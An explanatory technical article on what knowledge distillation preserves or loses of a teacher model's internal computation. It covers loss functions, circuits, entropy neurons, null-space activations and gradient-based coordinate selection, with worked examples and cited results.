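# What Knowledge Distillation Keeps and Loses of a Model's Internal Computation

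## What does a student copy when it is distilled from a teacher?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and costly to run, and the student is small enough for a phone or a cheap server. Both networks process the same inputs, and an optimiser adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) until the student's outputs come close to the teacher's. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual mathematical form. It built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already compressed an ensemble of models into a single small one.

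Developers now use distillation routinely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models that it had trained on text R1 generated. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the French company Mistral AI, describes how the company cut a model of 24 billion parameters down to 14, 8 and 3 billion, and after each cut trained the smaller model on the original model's output probabilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the original model scored 81.0, the 14-billion student 79.4 and the 3-billion student 70.7.

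Scores like these measure outputs, and two networks can give the same answers through different internal steps. Hinton and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge is best thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. If a student reproduced that mapping on every possible input, its internal steps would hardly matter. But a student can only be trained to match the teacher on a finite set of inputs, the distillation set, and what it does on other inputs depends on how it computes its answers.

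### Logits, temperature and the loss

A classifier gives each option a score, its logit. A language model does the same for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a dog:

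| Class | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training label gives only the correct class, such as "dog". The teacher's probabilities also show that this dog looks much more like a wolf than a lorry. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

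Training on this information requires a measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p. The usual choice is the KL divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two agree. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) write the distillation loss as the average KL divergence over the distillation set, with the same temperature applied to both models.

Suppose a student has the right logit for dog but has swapped those for wolf and lorry, giving (4, 0, 2). Its loss on the label "dog" is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, because both give "dog" a probability of 0.87. The KL divergence from the teacher is zero for the copy but 0.20 for the swapped student at T = 1. At T = 2 the swapped student's divergence is 0.15. Gradients from softened targets shrink roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply this part of the loss by T² when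 they combine it with ordinary labels. This raises the swapped student's 0.15 to 0.62, about three times its value at T = 1.

The gradient of the distillation loss for each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, the student's probability minus the teacher's, divided by the temperature. When T is very high, it becomes proportional to the gap between the two models' logits, so the student has to match all of them, even the very negative ones. When T is low, an option to which both models give almost no probability has almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues thought that ignoring very negative logits could help or hurt, since they may be noise or may carry useful information. When they shrank a student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which they took to suggest that a very small student can do better by ignoring those logits.

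Their experiments used handwritten digits and networks that are tiny by present standards. A teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 test errors. A student with 800 units per layer made 146 when they trained it on labels alone and 74 when they also trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the distillation set. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they manually raised its bias for that class to the value that gave the best overall test performance. So the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits carried a good deal of information about 3s. This had a limit, since a student trained only on 7s and 8s still got 13.2% of the test set wrong after a similar correction.

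A language model produces a set of probabilities at every position in a text, and the loss averages the KL divergence over positions, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) sets out. Hinton and colleagues found that adding a small term for the correct labels helped, whereas Mistral's engineers got better results from the KL term alone. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) uses the loss −Σ p log q, which differs from the KL divergence by a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so it trains the student in the same way.

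Distillation methods also differ in which model writes the training text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) distinguishes training on passages the teacher produced from training on the student's own attempts, which the teacher scores token by token. In the second case, the teacher's scores correct the student in situations it actually encounters.

### The parts of a transformer

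Almost all current language models are transformers, and most interpretability researchers describe a transformer's structure the way Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied toy models of at most two layers, but their description of the architecture also applies to large models.

The model first turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head takes something from the residual stream at other tokens, normally earlier ones, and adds a transformed version of it at the current token. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, usually with about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. What a component adds stays in the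 sum unless a later component adds something that cancels it. After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the vector, and the output matrix converts it into one logit per token in the vocabulary. In one line:

logits = output matrix × normalise(token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)

Output distillation constrains the left-hand side of this equation, the logits. Many different sums on the right produce the same logits on a given input, and so the same loss.

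The smallest GPT-2, the teacher in much of the circuit-level research, has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters. Its student, DistilGPT-2, has 6 layers of 12 heads and 82 million parameters. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral has 40 layers of 32 query heads, 1,280 in all, and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. Haskins and Adams explain that they centred their study on the GPT-2 pair because full circuits are harder to extract and compare in larger models. The same difficulty has limited most of the field's detailed evidence to models of about that size.

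### Logit difference, ablation, patching and circuits

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For "dog" and "wolf" it is 4 − 2 = 2, so the teacher gives "dog" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "wolf". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to the alternatives for this kind of work. Components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to a logit difference also roughly add up, but their contributions to a probability do not.

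Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, commonly zero or the activation's average over a dataset, to test how the output changes. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model relied on that component for those inputs. If the logit difference doesn't change, the component may still matter, because some models have backup heads that take over much of a main head's function when it is ablated.

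Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher saves an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching is more precise than ablation, which also removes whatever else the activation carried, such as the fact that the sentence is in English.

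A circuit is a small set of connected components that together produce most of a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers typically search for one by working backwards from the output and keeping the connections whose disruption changes the result, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes. To check a candidate, they ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that circuit scores change with choices about how to ablate, so a circuit is always specific to a task, a set of prompts and a method.

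### Which part of the teacher the student has to match

The loss above compares output probabilities, but one could put almost any observable feature of the teacher in their place. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the general case as

minimise over S: average over x in the distillation set of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

where T is now the teacher and S the student, φ is whichever signal the trainer decided to observe, and d measures the mismatch. Wang's point about the formula is that it constrains φ on those inputs and nothing else. "Distilling on a subset of the computation" therefore means very different things depending on φ, and each version calls for a different degree of access to the teacher.

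| What the student matches | What the trainer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Generated text | Answers to prompts, for instance through a paid interface |
| Output probabilities | Logits or probabilities at every position |
| Chosen layers | Internal activations, in practice the weights |
| Chosen heads or coordinates | Internal activations, and a rule for pairing them with parts of the student |
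| One circuit | Internal activations, and the ability to ablate and patch in order to find the circuit |

With text alone, the student learns to give high probability to the teacher's outputs, which are only samples from the teacher's distribution. A hundred samples from the teacher in the example would contain "dog" about 87 times and "lorry" once or twice, so the trainer has to collect many answers to learn what a single list of logits would have shown. Often the trainer can get only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of teachers that outsiders can query only for text, and the same restriction applies to the frontier models that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses to train small web-browsing agents.

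The output probabilities a student learns from may also be incomplete. A vocabulary can run to 151,936 tokens, the figure in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), and storing a probability for every token at each position of a large corpus takes a lot of space. Trainers therefore sometimes keep only the highest few, which hold most of the probability, though earlier studies cited in that paper found that keeping too few makes the student worse. Matching probabilities also used to require that teacher and student split text into the same tokens, but newer methods relax this, according to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026).

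Feature distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's layers, requires choosing which student layer to pair with which teacher layer. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives this architecture-specific pairing as a reason to prefer logits. If the two residual streams differ in width, training also requires a learned projection between them. The student can instead match a narrower target, such as the attention pattern of particular heads or particular entries of an activation vector. The narrowest target is a single circuit, which someone must first find. Most of these methods also use an output loss.

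### Weights that pass on before training

Everything so far concerns a signal that reaches the student during training. Many students also start with pieces of the teacher already inside them.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) describe the best-documented early case in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. They built a student of 66 million parameters by copying every second layer of a 110-million-parameter teacher. They then trained it with three losses, one for matching the teacher's output probabilities, one for matching the direction of its hidden states, and one for the ordinary task of filling in masked words. To see what each part of this method contributed, they left out one at a time and measured the change in the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

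| Change to the recipe | Change in GLUE score |
|---|---|
| No output-probability loss | −2.96 |
| No hidden-state loss | −1.46 |
| No masked-word loss | −0.31 |
| All three losses, but random starting weights | −3.69 |

Starting from random weights hurt the student's performance more than removing any one of the losses. This result comes from a single pair of small models from 2019, with about 90 hours of training on eight graphics cards. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but the result suggests that the copied layers mattered at least as much as training to imitate the teacher. DistilGPT-2 also began with layers copied from its teacher.

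Mistral's engineers initialise each Ministral model by pruning a larger model. They drop whole layers, shrink the MLPs, and rotate the residual stream so that they can keep the directions along which activations vary most. The student's weights come from the larger model, but because of the rotation, a coordinate in the student no longer corresponds to any single coordinate in the larger model.

A student that inherits layers from its teacher does not necessarily inherit the teacher's ability. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth kept half of its teacher's layers and was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) measured its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 23.9%, roughly half the unpruned model's score. This result comes from one public checkpoint and does not separate the effect of the missing layers from that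 of the training data.

When a student starts with weights copied from its teacher, an attention head that behaves like one of the teacher's may do so because of distillation or because it was copied before training. Telling these apart requires a second student with the same architecture and losses but random starting weights. Sanh and colleagues trained such a student, but they compared only its benchmark scores.

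## What happens to teacher activations that leave the logits unchanged?

A student that starts from random weights and trains only on the teacher's output probabilities can learn about the teacher only through the loss. A short calculation shows exactly what the loss contains.

As before, p stands for the teacher's probabilities on one input and q for the student's. Of the KL divergence between them, only the part −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ changes as the student trains. If the student's logits are z and the temperature is T, the softmax formula gives log qᵢ = zᵢ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T). A small rise in the logit zⱼ therefore raises log qⱼ at the rate 1/T, and lowers every log qᵢ (log qⱼ included) at the rate qⱼ/T. Weighting these changes by p, whose entries sum to one, gives the gradient from the previous section:

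∂loss/∂zⱼ = (qⱼ − pⱼ)/T

The optimiser adjusts weights rather than logits, so the chain rule adds one more factor. For any student weight θ,

∂loss/∂θ = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)/T × ∂zⱼ/∂θ

That last factor depends on the student alone. The teacher enters through p and nowhere else.

Two teachers can have the same logits on every input in the distillation set and still differ a great deal internally. For example, one might have an extra attention head whose output a later layer cancels. If we train one student on each teacher's logits, with the same starting weights and the same order of inputs, both students get the same gradient at every step and end up with the same weights.

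If the student generates its own training text, the argument also requires the two teachers to produce the same logits on that text. It no longer applies if the student starts with layers copied from its teacher or if the loss compares hidden layers, because the teacher's internal activity can then affect the student other than through the logits.

### How far do the outputs fix the inside?

A student might still learn the teacher's activations if no others could produce the same outputs. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) examine when this holds for the last vector before the output matrix. Suppose two models give identical probabilities on every input and their last vectors have the same width. If these vectors vary in every direction and the output matrix responds to every direction, then one model's last vector is an invertible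 linear transformation of the other's. The theorem doesn't constrain the earlier layers, and the two models can have different architectures.

Real students never match the teacher's logits exactly, and an approximate match guarantees much less than an exact one. Nielsen and Marconato (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map brings their last vectors close together. This can happen because a large change in the logit of an option with almost no probability barely changes the KL divergence, but can require a large change in the vector that produces the logit.

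The later paper tested this by distilling small image classifiers. In one experiment, the images showed birds from 33 classes, and each bird also had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The researchers trained the teacher so that a linear classifier could recover both class and attribute from its ten-dimensional last vector. Students trained with the KL divergence classified the birds at least as accurately as the teacher, but a linear classifier recovered the attribute from their last vectors only slightly more often than chance, which is 3%. When Nielsen and colleagues instead trained students to minimise the absolute differences between student and teacher logits, attribute accuracy was only 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

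So KL training can lose information that barely affects the probabilities. But some of this information may have been lost for another reason. The logit-matching students also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, which suggests that the KL-trained students had not trained as well as they could. A high temperature should also help keep the information, since it brings KL training close to logit matching.

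*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough indication of how much a language model's neurons can vary under the same training. It compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model of about 350 million parameters, that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one version had counterparts in the others whose responses to the same text matched theirs clearly more closely than a random baseline. Two models may hold the same information in different combinations of neurons, so they may have more in common than this count suggests. Still, there is little reason to expect a student that starts from its own random weights to end up with its teacher's particular neurons.

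### Ignored, compensated and silent activations

Researchers often call an activation unimportant because ablating it does not change the logits. This can happen for quite different reasons, which have different consequences for a student.

The activation may lie in a direction v that the output matrix W maps to zero (Wv = 0). Adding v to the final hidden vector just before the multiplication then leaves the logits unchanged. Adding it before the final normalisation can still change them, because v can change the vector's length and therefore the result of the normalisation. One direction in GPT-2 has no effect wherever it is added. Every component takes its input through LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. A student therefore loses nothing by not learning about that direction.

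Some heads compensate for others. Suppose head A adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and head B adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A then leaves the logit unchanged, even though A normally supplies those 2 units. The distillation loss depends on the total, so the student must get the 2 units from somewhere. But no heads are missing during training, so the loss never penalises a student for lacking a backup. A small student will therefore probably keep the contribution and drop the backup, though this is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result. The missing backup would matter if someone later pruned or edited the student.

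Neurons that seem redundant may also have functions of their own. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many apparent duplicates they found, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few pairs had nearly identical weights, which they thought favoured two explanations. The neurons might average out one another's errors, or they might respond alike to common features but differently to rarer ones. If the second explanation is right, ablating one of these neurons on ordinary text would make it look redundant when it isn't.

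Finally, an activation may not occur on the distillation set. One of the GPT-2 Medium neurons responds only to medical writing, such as PubMed abstracts. If that model were distilled on a set with no medical writing, deleting the neuron from the teacher would not change the training targets, so by the gradient argument the student would come out the same. Its behavior on medical abstracts would then depend on what it can generalize from other text.

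The student may be able to generalize well beyond the distillation set, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with 3s. But the relevant activations in their teacher did affect its outputs, since its probabilities for images of other digits carried information about 3s. A capability that the teacher suppresses throughout the distillation set is a harder case, because the teacher's outputs there may contain no information about it.

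Output distillation has nothing to copy from a direction that never affects the logits. When the teacher's components compensate for one another, distillation reproduces only their total effect. When activations don't affect the logits on the training inputs but do on others, distillation leaves the behaviour that depends on them unconstrained. Ablation can give a score of zero in all three cases, so a zero score doesn't distinguish between them.

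### Entropy neurons

Language models use some of the activation directions that leave the logits unchanged, even though these look like the safest ones to discard. Gurnee and colleagues found an example while studying neurons with large weights. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model but the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron.

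When the researchers forced one neuron's activation higher, the correct next token's rank hardly changed, but the output distribution became much flatter, which raised its entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread). They called this neuron an entropy neuron. They also noted cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy, and warned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value does not establish how the model normally uses it.

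In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism, mainly in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, released in 2019). They selected six last-layer neurons that had large output weights but shifted all the logits by nearly the same amount. A uniform shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The only other way a last-layer neuron can influence the output is by changing the length of the final hidden vector, which changes the number LayerNorm divides it by.

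To separate these routes, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. If x is the final hidden vector, nᵢ the neuron's activation, n̄ᵢ its average and wᵢ its output weights, the vector after ablation is

x′ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ

They then measured the change in the model's next-token loss in two ways:

total effect = average of |loss with x − loss with x′|

direct effect = the same average, but with x′ divided by the number LayerNorm had used for x

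The share of a neuron's effect that passes through the rescaling is 1 − direct/total. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The direct effect is so small because the entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into directions that the output matrix shrinks to almost zero. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix converts the residual stream's 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. When Stolfo and colleagues sorted these factors from largest to smallest, they found a sharp drop to almost zero at about the 755th. The roughly a dozen directions after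 the drop form the matrix's effective null space.

This also weakens the guarantee about last vectors. Nielsen and colleagues bound the difference between two models' last vectors by a quantity divided by the smallest singular value of certain matrices built from the output matrix. If the output matrix has a singular value near zero, those matrices do too, and the bound allows almost any difference. Two models with a null space like GPT-2's could therefore have nearly the same logits but very different activations in that space. Nielsen and colleagues didn't calculate the bound for GPT-2, but this conclusion follows from their formula.

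Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, up to Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and the first-generation Gemma 2B. Training choices may partly explain the difference. The researchers compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. The version trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. A student's training recipe may therefore affect whether it has much of a null space.

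The neurons' function is easiest to see on repeated text. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, the model can copy using induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The model becomes very confident, and one entropy neuron becomes much more active. Capping this neuron at its average activation from the first pass cut the output entropy by up to 70%. On naturally repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. Disabling the strongest induction head lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, so the neuron's activity depends partly on attention heads several layers earlier.

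The neuron hedges the model's predictions, slightly increasing the loss when the model's most probable token is correct but preventing a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

### A worked example

A hidden vector of three numbers, (2, 1, c), is enough to reproduce the effect. The model first divides the vector by its root mean square, √((2² + 1² + c²)/3). Many recent models use this simpler version of LayerNorm. The output matrix then passes on the first two coordinates as the logits of two tokens and drops the third.

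| c | Root mean square | Logits | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.55 and 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 0.76 and 0.38 | 0.59 |

Raising c from 0 to 4 makes the model less confident without changing the ranking. If the normalisation divisor is held at 1.29, changing c has no effect, so c affects the output only through the normalisation.

Hedging with the higher value of c raises the loss from 0.38 to 0.52 when the top token is correct and lowers it from 1.15 to 0.90 when the other token is correct. Raising c therefore reduces the average loss whenever the top token is correct less than about 64% of the time.

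Suppose we want to distil only the important part of this teacher, and we rank its coordinates by their direct effect on the logits. The third coordinate ranks last, so this rule discards it along with the hedge. Ranking by gradient can fail in the same way, because the gradient of both logits with respect to c is zero at c = 0.

Output distillation, by contrast, trains the student only to match the same teacher's output probabilities, which are 0.68 on one input and 0.59 on the other. Any activations that produce those probabilities will do. For example, a student with only two coordinates could produce the vectors (2.45, 1) and (1.48, 1), which give the same two probabilities after each is divided by its root mean square. This student reproduces the teacher's lower confidence on the second input without having anything like the teacher's third coordinate.

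The student still has to recognise when to hedge. If it cannot tell the two inputs apart, it minimises average KL divergence by giving the top token the average of the two target probabilities, about 0.64, on both. A student of GPT-2 that cannot detect repetition well would lose the hedge on repeated text, even though the targets contained it. All this is inferred from the loss and a toy model.

### More than confidence

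*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what a selection rule would discard with the null space. The researchers studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Near the end of the model, only 0.4% of the features lay substantially in the ten directions to which the output matrix is least sensitive, but three quarters of those features were active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

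When the researchers ablated these null-space features, some ablations shifted the output entropy far more than ablating random features did. For the feature with the largest effect, the shift became much smaller once they held the normalisation factor fixed, as one would expect if the feature worked like an entropy neuron. Ablating other null-space features barely changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of these are involved in attention sinks, where many heads attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. Null-space features were also hard to interpret from the text that activated them, so someone who chose features to distil by reading examples would probably miss them.

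Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons can affect the answer itself. They gave models a false statement followed by its own opening words, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, normally continued this prompt with "English", but it answered "Japanese" after the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons.

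Such switches were rare. When Phi-1.5 had originally given the fact it learned in training, ablating entropy neurons switched 0.4% of its answers to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The difference was larger when the original answer had come from neither source, at 2.5% compared with 0.3%. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figure for entropy neurons was 6.2%.

Dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which is largest, so either these neurons do more than rescale, or a fixed bias added after the normalisation changes which logit is largest. Either way, activations in a real model's null space can still slightly affect its output. Discarding entropy neurons would mostly worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and would change a small number of answers.

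### Would a distilled student hedge too?

How much of the teacher's confidence the student learns depends first on the training signal. The teacher's full probabilities show how uncertain it was at every position, while generated text carries far less of this information. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that students trained on a single sampled answer per prompt tend towards narrower distributions than their teacher's. The argument assumes that the average of the students' distributions is no more spread out than the teacher's distribution. This held for at least 99.96% of prompts in the paper's test, which used the variety of sentence embeddings as a stand-in for entropy.

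The teacher's level of confidence may also be wrong for the student. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that larger models normally have lower entropy because they predict text better. A student that kept a large teacher's confidence on unfamiliar inputs but made more mistakes on them would be overconfident.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, came close to testing whether a network finds another way to hedge once it loses the original one, though they used fine-tuning rather than distillation. They replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2, one at a time, with a version that divides by a constant, and fine-tuned the model as they went. Entropy neurons can no longer rescale anything in such a model. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest were still identifiable from their weights, but ablating them no longer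 had any effect.

The model's loss on the fine-tuning distribution was only 0.025 higher than that of a normally fine-tuned copy, but its confidence changed more. Average output entropy fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the earlier figure as 0.0019, which is outside its reported interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Training on real text rewards good calibration, yet 500 steps did not restore the original level. The researchers suspect that the entropy neurons account for only part of the overconfidence.

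The largest model, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters, had a worse problem, which did not show up in its fine-tuning loss. On the Pile, a broad collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median was almost unchanged, at 1.09 against 1.01, so a few sequences caused nearly all of the increase. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, such as certain control characters, the average fell back to 2.4.

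A distilled student is better placed than these models to rebuild a lost hedge, because it usually keeps a working normalisation step, trains for much longer and sees the teacher's full probabilities. Even so, the experiment suggests that a network may not rebuild one just because doing so would lower the loss.

Finding entropy neurons in a student would not show where they came from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with further-trained versions and found that they shared most of their entropy neurons, even though their confidence differed. The later versions started from the base models' weights, so this overlap is unsurprising. Overlap between DistilGPT-2 and its teacher would also be unsurprising, because DistilGPT-2 started with layers copied from the teacher.

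Gemma 2 2B is more informative because Google trained it by output distillation from a larger model. Its null-space features show that a student trained this way can have this kind of mechanism, but not that the mechanism came from the teacher. The gradient argument suggests that it didn't, since a teacher that produced the same probabilities without any entropy neurons would have given the student the same training. Any entropy neurons in a student develop during its own training, unless it inherits weights from the teacher or trains on the teacher's hidden activations.

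## If only some activations are copied, how are they chosen and what is dropped?

A student trained on its teacher's hidden activations can learn information that is absent from the logits, but its own hidden vectors are usually smaller than the teacher's. GPT-2 Medium represents each token with 1,024 numbers, and GPT-2 Small uses 768. If a student the size of GPT-2 Small copies GPT-2 Medium's hidden vector number for number, it has to leave out 256 of the numbers. Some students have hidden vectors less than half the size of their teacher's.

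The early methods matched whole layers. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (Cooper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits FitNets with starting the practice in 2015. FitNets first trained an image classifier to reproduce a teacher's intermediate layer and used the outputs only in a second stage. TinyBERT, from 2020, trained each layer of a small BERT to match one of several evenly spaced teacher layers and that layer's attention maps, which record how much each token attends to every other. MiniLM and its successor focused on attention in a single layer at or near the end of the teacher. The size of an attention map depends on the number of tokens, so a student with narrower layers than the teacher can match one directly.

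Hidden vectors are harder to copy when the student's are narrower than the teacher's. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, a learned matrix that expands the student's vector to the teacher's width, with a penalty on the squared difference between the two. If the matrix expands 312 numbers to 768, the student's vectors still fill at most 312 independent directions. The squared error is smallest when those are the directions in which the teacher's vector varies most, whether or not the teacher's output depends on them.

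### Ranking coordinates by gradient

*What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) proposes choosing activations by their effect on the output instead. Its method, Flex-KD, works on the teacher's last hidden vector h. It reduces the teacher's output to one number, f, the sum of the log-probabilities of all the options, and then proceeds as follows.

1. For each input x, compute how fast f changes with each coordinate of h, ignoring the sign: gᵢ(x) = |∂f/∂hᵢ|. For text, average this over the token positions.
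2. Average over the training data to get one score per coordinate, Gᵢ.
3. Sort the scores from largest to smallest. The tail mass, Tail(k), is the sum of all scores after the first k. If it is close to zero, k coordinates account for nearly all of the measured sensitivity.
4. Keep as many top coordinates as the student has. The student's width therefore sets the cut-off, whether or not the tail mass is small at that point.
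5. Pair each kept coordinate with one student coordinate and minimise Σₘ (1 − Cₘ)², where Cₘ is the correlation between the two across a batch of inputs.

Correlation ignores scale, so the loss is zero if a teacher coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 6 on three inputs and its partner in the student takes 10, 20 and 60. The method needs no learned matrix. Ranking the coordinates of BART-large, a 406-million-parameter summarisation model, took under half a minute.

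With this choice of f, a coordinate can score zero on an input even though it decides which of two tokens is more likely. If there are V possible tokens, the derivative of f with respect to token j's logit is 1 − Vpⱼ, where pⱼ is that token's probability. Two equally likely tokens therefore have the same derivative, so if a coordinate raises one's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, the two effects on f cancel.

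Saadi and Wang justify the ranking with a bound. If someone adds a small change δ to the teacher's hidden vector, then

average of |f(h + δ) − f(h)| ≤ Σᵢ Gᵢ|δᵢ| + an error of order ‖δ‖²

The sum splits into one part for the kept coordinates and one for the dropped coordinates. The part for the dropped coordinates is at most Tail(k) as long as no coordinate changes by more than 1. So if Tail(k) is small, small changes to the dropped coordinates have little effect on f on average.

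This bound has several limitations. Removing a coordinate is often a large change, and for large changes the error term can dominate. The bound limits an average over inputs, so the effect on a single input can be far larger. It also covers only f, and the probabilities can shift while the sum of their logarithms stays the same. The bound doesn't involve the student, and Saadi and Wang describe the tail mass as a property of the teacher's representation, not a guarantee that training enforces.

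### How well the ranking works

To test the ranking, Saadi and Wang removed coordinates from a fine-tuned teacher and measured its score on three GLUE tasks. The tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). The teacher's scores before any removal match those of the paper's GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019.

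| Half of the coordinates removed | RTE | STS-B | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.23 | 88.23 | 94.49 |
| Lowest-ranked half | 68.59 | 88.23 | 94.15 |
| Random half | 66.43 | 87.96 | 94.27 |
| Highest-ranked half | 54.51 | 81.75 | 93.46 |

Removing the lowest-ranked half had almost no effect. (The small gain on RTE is one extra correct answer out of 277.) Removing a random half also did little harm, and slightly less on SST-2. So the last layer has a lot of redundancy for these tasks, and the ranking is mostly not the reason the lowest-ranked half can be removed safely. Removing the top half gives better evidence for the ranking, because it brought RTE accuracy close to guessing, though it lowered SST-2 accuracy by only one point.

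The main test of the distillation method itself used IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. In this test, Flex-KD trained the student on the labels and the chosen coordinates, without matching the teacher's output probabilities.

| Training method | GPT-2, 345M to 124M | BERT, 110M to 14M |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.47 | 94.06 |
| Labels only | 94.20 | 89.24 |
| Output distillation | 94.21 | 89.58 |
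| Learned projection | 94.01 | 89.39 |
| Whole-layer similarity (CKA) | 94.65 | 90.13 |
| Flex-KD | 95.09 | 90.60 |

Flex-KD closed about 70% of the gap between output distillation and the teacher for GPT-2, and about 23% for BERT, where the student kept only 312 of 768 coordinates. Output distillation is a weak baseline here, since for GPT-2 it did no better than training on the labels alone.

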